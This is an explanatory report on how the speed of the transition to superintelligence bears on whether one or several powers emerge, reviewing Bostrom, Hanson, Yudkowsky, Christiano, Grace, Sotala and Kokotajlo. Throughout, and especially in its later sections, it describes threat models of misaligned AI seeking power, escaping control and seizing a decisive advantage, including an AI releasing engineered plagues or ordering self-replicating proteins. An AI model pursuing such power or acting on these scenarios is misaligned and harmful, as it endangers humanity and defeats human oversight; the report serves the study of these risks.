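# How the speed of the transition to superintelligence affects whether one power or many emerge from it

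## The interval, the lead and the number of powers

Takeoff speed is how fast artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to ability far beyond it. For more than a decade, writers on AI have linked this speed to how many powers emerge from the transition. If the transition takes days, the first developer, state or AI system to complete it may be so far ahead that nobody can resist it. If it takes decades, competitors have time to follow, and several powers may complete it at about the same time. Writers define the main concepts in this argument differently, which accounts for some of their disagreement about takeoff.

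### Where the interval starts and ends

The interval is the calendar time the transition takes, from early transformative AI to superintelligence. Early transformative AI can do most research and economic work about as well as skilled people, with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Holden Karnofsky set that standard in 2016, when he proposed to call AI transformative if it caused a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, reports that forecasters often translate this into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

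Neither end of the interval is sharply defined, and moving either one changes its length. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) starts the interval at a system that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. It ends the interval at a superintelligence that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Measuring between those two points gives a longer interval than measuring from skilled professionals to the best individual humans, even though the events are the same.

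In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by their length, counting from human-level machine intelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades or centuries. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, notes that the classes differ in what people can still do during the takeoff. A legislature, for example, could act during a takeoff that lasted a decade but not one that lasted an afternoon. Bostrom also identified a crossover within the interval, after which the AI's own work drives most of its further improvement. If better algorithms and training methods alone sustain that feedback, without more or better chips, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

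Other writers define fast and slow differently. The Global Priorities Project, a research group, calls a takeoff over months fast and one over years slow. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an economic test, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Even that would be extremely rapid growth by historical standards. A nine-month interval is therefore moderate for Bostrom and fast for the Global Priorities Project. It could even be slow for Christiano, if weaker AI had doubled world output over the four years before. Sarma and colleagues point out that economic definitions and those based on time give different results when capabilities advance rapidly inside a laboratory before anyone deploys them. The interval in this report is based on capability. It runs from the first system of one kind to the first system of the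 other, whether or not the public has heard of either. A shorter interval means a faster takeoff, but the number of months or years is more informative than the label "fast" or "slow".

### Leads and decisive advantages

A lead is the distance between the front-runner and the next competitor, usually measured in time, and the competitor's lag is the same distance. A clock-time lead is how long the competitor needs to reach the front-runner's current capability. A capability lead is how much more the front-runner can do at a given moment, and it can widen while the clock-time lead stays the same.

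A lead matters to world politics when it confers a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for technological and other advantages large enough to allow complete world domination. Later writers have tightened the definition. Takahashi (2018), in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, requires the holder to have an effective countermeasure to every move its opponents could make. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, adopt a version in which the holder can secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely, so an advantage that rivals could erode in five years would not qualify.

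A decisive advantage is relative to what others have. The encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 would not suffice today. It adds that destruction may require much less than domination, so an actor might be able to wreck civilisation without being able to rule it. Because the advantage is relative, reaching superintelligence first does not automatically confer it. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that rivals just short of superintelligence may be able to resist the front-runner. It cites as a precedent the atomic bomb, which the United States had first but which did not give it dominance over the Soviet Union.

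The same episode is also an example of a state choosing not to use its advantage. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* notes that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union in 1947, while the American monopoly lasted, and treats this as a war the United States would have won automatically. That is open to doubt, because the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its army, territory and industry in 1941 and 1942, and the early American arsenal was small. The case is good evidence that a state can decline to press a large advantage, but much weaker evidence that the advantage was decisive.

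Patell and Guest propose a policy they call restraint, under which the United States might possess AI that would let it overrun its adversaries but credibly commit not to threaten their survival. One obstacle is that intentions can change once overwhelming power is within reach, so even a sincere promise made beforehand may not reassure anyone. An AI system in the same position might have fewer reasons to hold back than a government. In Bostrom's view, as Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports it, many of the considerations that stop people from exploiting such an advantage would not apply to an artificial system. One example is risk aversion, since most people will not bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it.

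### Singletons

Bostrom coined the term "singleton" to cover world domination and other ways to end up with a single power at the top. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

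A world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful AI would fit the definition. So would a democratic world republic that states formed by treaty, which means a singleton can arise without conquest. Bostrom even counts a self-enforcing moral code, if people and machines everywhere followed it and it coordinated their behaviour closely enough. A singleton could also contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race. But with a singleton, Bostrom writes, "all the eggs are in one basket", because no outside society remains to overtake, invade or simply embarrass a bad one.

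A decisive strategic advantage and a singleton can thus occur separately. The treaty-made republic is a singleton, although no member ever held a decisive advantage over the others. A state that holds such an advantage but leaves its rivals alone has not created a singleton. The two are usually linked because an agency with a decisive lead could use it to keep everyone else from catching up.

An outcome is unipolar if one actor holds a decisive strategic advantage. It is multipolar if several actors of comparable power reach superintelligence and none can overrule the rest. Takahashi distinguishes two kinds of multipolar world, one where an AI could become dominant but treaties or politics prevent it, and one where technical limits rule out dominance altogether. Only the first could become unipolar if the treaties failed. *Paths to singleton* describes humanity's present situation as a potentially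 unstable multipolar arrangement and expects a singleton, once it exists, to last. Bostrom claims only that a singleton might be permanently stable, given good enough surveillance and security technology.

### One or many of what?

The terms "unipolar" and "multipolar" come from international relations, where they describe the number of powerful states. Writers on AI apply them to different things. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *the polarity problem draft*, count superintelligent AI systems. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* applies "unipolar" both to laboratories that a government has drawn into a national project and to a single AI that has escaped control, which are very different futures for the people living in them. The terms are clear only when the writer specifies whether they apply at the level of AI systems, developers (the companies and laboratories that build them)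 or states.

AI systems are hard to count because software can be copied exactly. Genewein and colleagues note that a copy can include a system's accumulated memory as well as its code, and that one superintelligence may consist of millions of instances working in parallel. A company that runs ten thousand copies of one model has a very large workforce, but it has not created ten thousand powers, just as an army's soldiers are not each a separate power. *Paths to singleton* assumes that agents with the same goals will coordinate well enough to count as one. That is a reasonable starting point for new copies, though copies with different owners, tasks and memories might develop different goals. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) criticises the field for expecting a single superintelligent agent rather than teams and institutions of agents. That may well be right about how AI will work,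 but it does not settle the number of powers, since one owner can still control a team of a million agents.

One dominant state might have three rival laboratories that all reach superintelligence years before any foreign competitor, and a government that can direct what they do with it. The outcome would be unipolar among states. It would be multipolar among developers, because the three would have comparable systems and none could overrule the other two. It would also be multipolar among AI systems, with three families of copies, at least as long as the families did not join forces and none of them broke free and subdued the rest. If the government merged the laboratories, the number of developers would fall to one and nothing would change for foreign states. If the government could not command the laboratories, it would host a powerful industry but hold no decisive advantage itself.

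How closely companies and governments are tied together therefore matters in any such case. Patell and Guest observe that in the United States companies have the strongest motivation and ability to build powerful AI, while the government could buy strategic capabilities from them or draw closer to them over time. Foreign governments may ignore the distinction between American companies and their government. Chinese military researchers, for example, read the success of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as a sign of American state power. Rivals abroad might thus prepare for a single dominant adversary while that country's laboratories are competing fiercely with each other.

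A state can also win the race against other states but lose control of its AI, which would then hold the power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) says that a state with a decisive advantage could turn international relations from anarchy into hierarchy, but it lists humanity's complete loss of control over the AI as a separate risk.

### Why the number matters if AI is misaligned

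Misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. Developers train a system largely by rewarding behaviour they can observe, so it may behave well in training while acquiring such a goal. Misaligned systems are dangerous when they seek power. They may do so without valuing power for its own sake, because money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. If one such system holds a decisive advantage, its goals determine the outcome and nobody can correct them. If several systems have comparable strength, some may restrain the others, but they may also fight or reach an agreement that leaves humans out.

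Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein illustrate the difference by supposing that each new superintelligence has a ten per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. A single ruler would give humanity one chance in ten, whereas in a large population about a tenth of the systems would be on humanity's side. The two philosophers tentatively judge the large population safer, provided that the systems do not fight persistent wars in which humans become casualties. The arithmetic also assumes that each system's alignment is independent of the others'. Systems that share designs, data or training methods may go wrong in the same way (correlated failure), and then a hundred of them offer little more protection than one. Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), adds that many comparable misaligned systems can also cause a catastrophe, because he is concerned with whether humans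 are excluded from power, however many systems hold it.

### The interval against the lead

The central intuition about takeoff and power, as Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe it, is that one might expect a unipolar outcome if the first AI system gains power quickly relative to the lag before the second arrives. They call this a natural first thought but say it still lacks precision.

Suppose a laboratory has a six-month lead and its rival later progresses at the same speed. If the interval lasts one month, the leader has superintelligence five months before the rival has even early transformative AI. If the interval lasts ten years, the rival enters it six months after the leader, and both are in it for the next nine and a half years. When the leader reaches superintelligence, the rival is 95 per cent of the way through the interval.

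In both cases the leader is the only one with superintelligence for exactly six months, but the length of the interval affects how prepared its opponent is. After a one-month interval, the opponent starts those six months with technology from before the whole transition. After a ten-year interval, it has had years of access to transformative AI, and time to build defences, form alliances or steal the leader's methods. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly argues that if the gains from superintelligence came gradually, other states could develop their own and keep rough military parity.

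Whether a six-month lead is enough in either case depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is whether attack or defence is easier for a given technology and level of investment. If the leader needs a year to disarm a rival, six months may be too short even with the one-month interval. A leader that needs only a week could win even after an interval of ten years if the rival has no defence ready.

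## The argument that a short interval produces one winner

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, made the best-known case for expecting a single winner. He spread it over two chapters, one about how fast AI would improve and one about what the front-runner could do with its lead. Reduced to numbered premises, the argument is:

1. Once AI is about as capable as a person, it soon passes the crossover and takes over most of its own improvement.
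2. This feedback makes the interval shorter than the usual gap between competitors in a technology race.
3. The leader therefore finishes the transition before the second project has started it.
4. The leader can turn superintelligence into world domination.
5. The leader, whether a group of people or the AI itself, would use that power to stop everyone else from catching up.

If all five hold, the result is a singleton. Bostrom's own argument was more cautious. He thought a slow takeoff was less likely than a fast or moderate one, but possible, and that a moderate takeoff could produce either one power or several. He also put the end of takeoff later than most writers do, at a "strong superintelligence" vastly more capable than all of humanity combined.

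### Self-improvement past the crossover

The premise about speed rests on a formula:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Nobody has units for either quantity, and Bostrom calls the expression merely qualitative. Under it, progress can speed up because more effort goes in or because improvement gets easier.

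The effort to improve the AI system comes from the system itself, the project that owns it and the rest of the world. At the crossover, the AI starts to contribute more than the other two combined. Until then, people do most of the work, and they will probably increase their effort as the system starts to look promising. After the crossover, each gain in the AI's ability increases the effort behind the next gain. If recalcitrance stays constant and the AI supplies all the effort, its intelligence grows exponentially.

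Growth is faster if improvement gets easier as the system improves. In one of Bostrom's worked examples, a constant human effort doubles the system's ability every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of hardware and software combined. Constant effort can produce steady doubling only if recalcitrance falls as fast as ability rises. He assumes recalcitrance keeps falling this way past the crossover and adds the AI's own growing effort. The next doubling then takes 7.5 months, ability reaches a thousand times its crossover level after 17.9 months, and the formula goes to infinity at 18 months. A real system would run into physical limits first. Bostrom's classification still makes this a moderate takeoff, because it lasts a year and a half even when measured only from the crossover.

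Bostrom had several reasons to expect low recalcitrance near the human level. There might be a hardware overhang, meaning enough spare computers to run vast numbers of copies as soon as the software works. There might also be a content overhang, since an AI that understood text like a ten-year-old but read at machine speed could master the Library of Congress within weeks. The field might lack only one key insight, and finding it could take AI straight past the human level. Finally, the difference between a dull person and Einstein looks large to people but may be tiny on the scale of possible minds, so an AI could cross it quickly.

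The 2018 essay *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls these arguments circular. For example, a distance on a scale of intelligence can be short and still take AI research a long time to cover. One reader replied that distance and time should at least be correlated. That is fair, but it gives no reason to expect days rather than years. The essay also argues that developers of a promising system would already be using about as much hardware as they could get. Bostrom had allowed for this, noting that the first human-level AI might need supercomputers that were too expensive to multiply easily.

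The content overhang has held up worst. A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* asked why a machine that reads so fast would not have read most of the internet before reaching human level. Developers have since trained language models that way. Another participant suggested that a weaker system might learn little from what it reads and then suddenly learn much more. That remains possible, but the argument would then depend on a jump in ability that itself needs explaining, instead of on the overhang.

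It is also unclear how near the crossover is to human-level AI. Katja Grace, who led the reading group, divided the fast-takeoff argument into ten steps in *Superintelligence 6* and did not think it succeeded. She considered the most controversial step to be the claim that rapid progress before the crossover must either become explosive by itself or mean that the crossover is close. In her example, if Google's staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working time on searches, a search engine that is ten per cent faster saves the company 0.05 per cent of its time, so the feedback exists but is negligible. An AI that writes software and runs experiments contributes far more to its own development than a search engine does, but it reaches the crossover only when it contributes more than everyone else combined.

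### How long competitors usually lag

To compare the interval with real leads, Bostrom collected dates for six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union considered strategically important.

| Technology | First | Second | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 or 1955 | 36 months |
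| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

The fusion bomb has two Soviet dates because the 1953 device used fusion reactions but did not get most of its power from them. The 36-month gap fits the later date. Bostrom warns that such gaps are often somewhat arbitrary because they depend on what counts as an equivalent capability.

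He concludes that lags of a few months to a few years are typical. A takeoff lasting days would be shorter than every gap in the table, and one lasting decades would be longer than all of them. The 18-month takeoff in his worked example is longer than three of the gaps and shorter than the other three. So the interval is plausibly shorter than the usual lag only if the takeoff is very rapid.

The table has only six cases, and all of them needed large physical installations. Bostrom thought mathematical discoveries might be a closer comparison for AI. British government cryptographers knew two central ideas of public-key cryptography by the early 1970s, and academics found them independently in 1976 and 1978. That lag was also a matter of years, although the British had kept their work secret. The two longest leads in the table, both in nuclear weapons technology, did not lead to world domination.

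Followers normally benefit from imitating the leader. Bostrom argues that a competitor who falls too far behind loses this benefit, because it no longer understands the leader's advances or lacks the technology to use them. An AI project might also leak less than a human organisation, since an AI has no disgruntled employees for competitors to bribe, though he concedes that software may be especially easy to steal. Even a rival that watched the leader closely might need many months to change its approach. A reader of his book objected that a rival with the leader's code could simply run it. Another replied that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was worse, and that the code might not suit its computers.

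The leader may not have to finish before its rival starts. Bostrom describes a twelve-month takeoff, with nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence. A leader six months ahead finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover, even though their transitions overlap by six months. Under the formula in his 18-month example, a rival just one month behind has multiplied its ability only about 25-fold when the leader's has grown a thousandfold. The third premise is therefore stronger than necessary, provided that growth accelerates this sharply near the end.

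### One project or a whole economy

All of this assumes that a project can improve largely on its own. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about that in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is their word for an AI's very rapid self-improvement. They agreed that AI could greatly accelerate growth, but they mainly disagreed about whether the growth would occur inside one project or spread through many firms that trade with and copy one another.

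Hanson asked readers to imagine being investors approached by a company called UberTool, which plans to build tools that improve its own toolmaking, keep the improvements secret, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Few investors would believe this, and he asked why a self-improving AI project deserved more credence. He compared UberTool to the work of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed without becoming radically more productive. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

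Yudkowsky argued that Engelbart's loop lacked its most important part, because better software did not give his team better brains. People have invented writing and science, but their brains have stayed the same since the first farmers. An AI that could redesign itself would improve the intelligence that makes the improvements. He also pointed out that chimpanzees have brains similar to human ones, with about a quarter of the volume, but nothing like human technology. He inferred that modest changes in a mind's design can enormously increase what it can do.

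By the end, Hanson had traced the disagreement to how much architecture (a system's basic design) matters compared with content (the many smaller skills and facts it contains). If progress comes mostly from content, and firms share standards and trade components, the whole AI industry may grow very quickly without any project getting far ahead. A local explosion would need a dense series of powerful architectural insights. Even twenty of them, each making the system twice as effective, would multiply its power by only about a million, which he thought was far too little to overtake the world. Yudkowsky replied that intelligence is mostly architecture, and that it is the ability to learn many things rather than knowledge of them.

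Later progress in AI partly supports both Hanson and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about learning, since general systems that learn have far outperformed hand-built stores of knowledge such as Cyc, a project Hanson admired and Yudkowsky did not. But the learning systems needed huge amounts of data and computing power as well as insight, and competing companies have built them on similar designs, which looks more like the industry Hanson described than a single inventor with a secret.

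They also disagreed about how much speed matters. Hanson understood Yudkowsky to expect a takeover within weeks. Yudkowsky answered that his argument would still work if the process took two years. Hanson replied that if others could see the AI after one year, they would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but not unheard of. If the process takes that long, then the outcome depends on secrecy and on what outsiders are willing to do.

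### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In a guest text in *Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014), Christiano observed that new technologies usually spread, because an inventor gains more by selling or leasing them widely than by hoarding them. He added that a small group with better technology will do further research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its technological advantage makes up for its small size. A team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to compete with the rest of the world. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

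One reader objected that a project might only have to match the world's armies, not the whole economy, or that it could steal what others produce. Christiano answered that a 10,000-fold gain would give the project only a modest share of world output, and that a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Theft helps only a project that is better at it than everyone else, and he thought a suddenly dominant firm was more likely to have its own assets seized. He took more seriously the possibility that the relative value of different resources could change abruptly. If AI research capacity suddenly became most of what mattered, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might then have 90 per cent. He also agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would bring a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised the world.

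The figure of 10,000 assumes a budget of a billion dollars, and multiplying the two gives ten trillion. A project that spent 100 billion would need only a hundredfold gain to reach the same sum, so larger AI budgets weaken this objection considerably. They also make it much harder for a project to take anyone by surprise. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* makes a separate argument against the objection, that a sufficient lead could be decisive even in a gradual transition.

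Grace added that before the crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from outside, which suggests that the outside world is improving about as fast. A project cannot easily pull ahead by using better chips and published research, because its competitors can use them too. In her earlier simple model, a project that starts at a tenth of the world's size and uses the world's help does not reach the crossover until it is as large as the world.

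Bostrom's framework partly answers Grace's point, because his formula counts outside effort only if it improves the system in question. A project may use public research while keeping its own discoveries private, and it may combine the two better than others do. Its competitors would then share only some of its acceleration. Grace's point is weaker after the crossover, when the leader's progress comes mostly from a system that only the leader has. Her argument gives reason to expect strong competitors at the crossover, but not to expect that they will keep up afterwards.

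### Whether capabilities jump

A surprise of the kind Christiano described requires a sudden jump in technology, and he argued in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that such jumps are rare. He wrote that a technology with large effects usually follows a worse version with smaller effects. His best counterexample was nuclear weapons, but that jump had special causes. Nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones, and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. He knew of no really good example of a single insight suddenly making an important technology work.

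His economic definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one, expresses the same view. In that case, AI somewhat weaker than the leader's will already have made other companies and states much richer, giving them reason and means to prepare. The leader will face opponents whose AI is only slightly older than its own. This rules out a secret project confronting an unprepared world, but not a decisive advantage, because when output doubles in a year, a small lead in time can still become a large lead in resources.

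People who expect a jump can point out that individual AI systems often go from useless to superhuman within days of training. Christiano thought this nearly irrelevant, because what matters is how much better the finished system is than the one developers could have trained some months earlier. Yudkowsky's chimpanzee example is harder to dismiss. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for technology or science, so large gains were available once selection began to favour those abilities. AI developers pursue useful abilities all the time and should miss fewer such gains, which makes a jump less likely, though they can still overlook something.

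The research group AI Impacts searched historical records for sudden jumps in progress. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2020) identified ten events that each advanced some measure by more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. They include the first nuclear weapons, for explosive power per unit of weight, and the George Washington Bridge, for length of span. Large jumps are thus uncommon but real. The group looked especially at technologies where it suspected jumps, so the count does not give the odds for an average technology. A jump in one measure also need not shift the balance of power, as the bridge illustrates.

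### Turning superintelligence into domination

A superintelligence on a computer still has to affect the physical world. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues that this requirement alone prevents a takeover within days. New weapons require experiments, and chemical or biological experiments do not run faster when the experimenter thinks faster. Factories, power supplies and raw materials take years to assemble. Until the AI is strong enough to defy governments, it also needs permits, contracts and employees.

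In reply, a reader quoted a scenario of Yudkowsky's in which an AI works out how proteins fold and emails a DNA sequence to a commercial laboratory. The laboratory sends back proteins that assemble themselves into a machine that builds better machines, and within days the AI has advanced nanotechnology. The essay's author objected that a parcel contains very little protein, but a little may be enough if the machines copy themselves. The greater difficulty is making them work at all. AI has since become very good at predicting protein structures, but no such machines have followed, which suggests that the later steps are the hard ones.

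Bostrom's case does not depend on nanotechnology. He also considers an AI that breaks into existing weapon systems, manipulates financial markets or persuades people to act for it, all of which use infrastructure that others have built. The objection about experiments applies less to these methods, but he expected them to be slower, and more time would give opponents more chances to notice and respond.

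Participants in the discussion of *Superintelligence 7* debated the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires as a precedent. One argued that a few hundred men with better technology had twice overthrown states of millions. Others replied that European diseases killed much of the population and that many local people joined the invaders. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo answered years later that an AI could find allies too, for instance by advising one side in a war between humans. The conquests show that a small force can win by exploiting divisions. They are weaker evidence about the effect of technology alone, because disease and allies contributed so much to the Spanish victories.

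A weaker competitor may not need to match the leader to survive. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* argues that countering an attempt at domination usually takes less time than becoming able to dominate. A state with nuclear weapons, for example, can threaten retaliation without winning the technology race.

### Why an AI might seize the advantage

The United States had a nuclear monopoly in 1946 but did not use it for conquest. It instead proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency and removed the great powers' vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union's opponents could have outvoted it. Bostrom gives several reasons why an AI in the same position as the United States might show less restraint.

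People and states avoid large gambles partly because they value each additional gain less than the last, whereas an AI might value every unit of resources equally. Many people also settle for an acceptable result or refuse certain acts whatever the benefit, and an AI might not. Uncertainty restrains people too, since revolutions often fail to deliver what their leaders promised. A superintelligence might be better at predicting the consequences of its actions.

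Conspirators also have to fear one another. Bostrom imagines a hundred people, sixty of whom could seize power and exclude the rest. Thirty-five of the sixty could then exclude the other twenty-five, and twenty of those thirty-five could exclude the remaining fifteen. So each of the hundred has a reason to defend the existing rules. An AI that is a single agent does not have this problem, although copies with different tasks and memories might.

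The last restraint is the loss of life and money that conquest would involve. Even during the American nuclear monopoly, a nuclear war of conquest would have killed huge numbers of people and been enormously expensive. A sufficiently advanced state might instead disarm everyone quickly and easily, with no deaths and almost no damage. This applies to human leaders as much as to AI, so it makes the fifth premise more plausible for a government that controls a superintelligence, even if the government keeps all its other inhibitions.

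These arguments show only that an AI could lack human restraint. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* notes that a system with several objectives might find that taking over the world would, on balance, serve them badly. The developer may also choose to sell its AI rather than keep it to itself. Grace points out that the copies of an AI could together be far more capable than humanity without forming a single power, because different customers would control them. She adds that a lone inventor of writing would probably have been wrong to keep it to themselves in a bid for power.

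### A decisive advantage without a fast takeoff

One AI might still win even if all the premises about speed are false. Kaj Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff*, argues that a fast takeoff is sufficient but not necessary for an AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly. In the classic argument, the AI is so superior in every respect that its victory seems assured. Sotala thinks it is more useful to ask which abilities an AI needs and how good it has to be at each. A single offensive ability may be enough if it exceeds humanity's defence against it.

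Sotala's example is an AI that is outstanding at biological warfare and moderately good at logistics and production. It releases plagues that devastate society, then uses drone factories it bought legally to build infrastructure and occupy abandoned facilities. It need not be better than people at science in general or improve itself explosively. Sotala cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who argues that attackers tend to benefit from new technology first, and that a defender has to stop every attack because a single success is enough for the attacker. Schneier also observes that society has mostly won so far because attackers could not do enough damage to bring it down.

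Sotala names several conditions for such an attack. An AI that depends on power stations run by people would need to be able to run its own before destroying those people. It would also need weapons that spare whatever it relies on. It may have an advantage over states in this respect, since they avoid engineered plagues partly because the disease could return to their own population. The AI's goals affect how much ability it needs. An AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi could accept almost any level of destruction, while one that wants living people to be happy would need a gentler and probably more difficult plan. An AI that expects humans to destroy it might attack even before it was sure that it could rebuild.

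These conditions make a takeover harder than the plague alone suggests, but none of them requires a short interval. During a slow takeoff, the AI would have longer to acquire the missing abilities, and automation would make it less dependent on human workers. Its opponents would also have longer to develop vaccines, detect the preparations and build AI of their own. Sotala's argument is therefore a reason not to be reassured by a slow takeoff, but it doesn't establish that attackers would gain more from the extra years than defenders.

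## Whether a lead grows or shrinks as progress accelerates

Sotala's AI wins a slow takeoff through one outstanding ability, but in 2019 Kokotajlo described a way to win with only an ordinary technological lead, if it lasts while everyone's progress speeds up. In his essay *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, which AI Impacts republished, he put the chance that a single AI project or AI system could take over the world at 30 per cent or more, even in a slow takeoff. A few months later he found a serious mistake in the essay. He had treated a lead measured in ideas as if it were a lead measured in years, but one can grow while the other shrinks.

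### A thirty-year lead in the industrial era

Kokotajlo was answering people who expected the transition to resemble the Industrial Revolution, with growth spread across many countries and firms that trade with and steal from one another. They argued that the front-runner would always face slightly weaker rivals who could combine against it. They often cited Christiano, who had described the future as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo accepted this description and tried to show that it would lead to a decisive advantage.

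Kokotajlo began by imagining Elo ratings, like those used in chess, for the military power of states and alliances from different eras. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 per cent of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would rate about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He also thought that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world of 30 years before. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within a decade, and a fighter plane could shoot down planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition.

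*The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in *Situational Awareness* by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes a similar point with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in, but an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

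This is good evidence that a 30-year technological lead wins battles, but weaker evidence that it would let one power control the world. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 but did not try to govern Iraq. The United States had at least as large a technological lead in Afghanistan after 2001, but the war still ended in political defeat. Germany's 1939 army, if sent back to 1910, would have struggled to find enough fuel because the oil industry was much smaller.

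If a 30-year lead was enough at the industrial pace, then a lead of 3 years should be enough at 10 times that pace, and about four months at 100 times. Kokotajlo thought leads of this length were fairly common in technology. He still had to explain how a project could keep one for several years while the whole world was speeding up.

### How a project could stay ahead

In Kokotajlo's simple model of hoarding, each project discovers innovations at its own rate and decides whether to publish each one or keep it secret. A project can use its own secrets and everything public, but not its rivals' secrets, so the project with the largest hoard has the most to work with, even if the rest of the world discovers far more in total. The leader in the model only has to hoard faster than each rival separately, which was Kokotajlo's answer to the objection that a winner would have to innovate faster than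 everyone else combined. If having more innovations also helps a project discover new ones faster, the leader's advantage in ideas widens further.

A leading project can lose its secrets through leaks, spying and sales. Kokotajlo did not expect leaks and spying to become 10 to 100 times as frequent, because projects would still consist of people working in ordinary institutions. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He also did not expect projects to be forced to sell their discoveries quickly, because he thought investors, a parent company or a government could fund a leading project for about five years. DeepMind had never made a profit at the time, and its parent company was covering losses of roughly a billion dollars a year.

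Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home by law, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled blueprints and expertise past customs officers. Kokotajlo argued that the effort failed because a whole economy has many more places to leak from than an AI project, and because Britain would have had to keep its secrets for decades.

In Kokotajlo's scenario, several leading AI companies "go quiet" early in the transition. They keep using public research but stop publishing their own. The front-runner starts a year ahead, and spying, leaks and sales cut this to six months by the middle of the transition. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. That requires a speed-up of 30 to 300 times, more than the 10 to 100 he originally assumed. At 10 to 100 times, six months equal 5 to 50 years, and reach the 30-year mark only if progress is at least 60 times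 as fast. His 30 per cent was a judgement about the whole argument, and he did not calculate it from the model.

### A lead in ideas and a lead in years

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo withdrew his claim that a project could probably keep its lead. His model had shown only that the leader's hoard would grow, and he had taken this to mean that the leader would stay the same number of years ahead. He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough for a DSA and that leads of that size were common.

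Suppose a leader has 100 ideas that its follower lacks, and the follower gains 50 ideas a year. The follower then needs two years to reach the leader's present position. If progress speeds up tenfold, the follower gains 500 ideas a year. The leader still has its 100 extra ideas, but the follower now needs only 0.2 years, or about ten weeks, to reach that position. The leader would need 1,000 extra ideas to remain two years ahead.

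Such a speed-up is conceivable. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that AI progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of AI research being fully automated. They assume that returns to research stay at the levels Ho and Whitfill estimated from historical data on AI progress, and that no other bottleneck appears. The follower in the example must also speed up, through its own automation or through discoveries that others publish.

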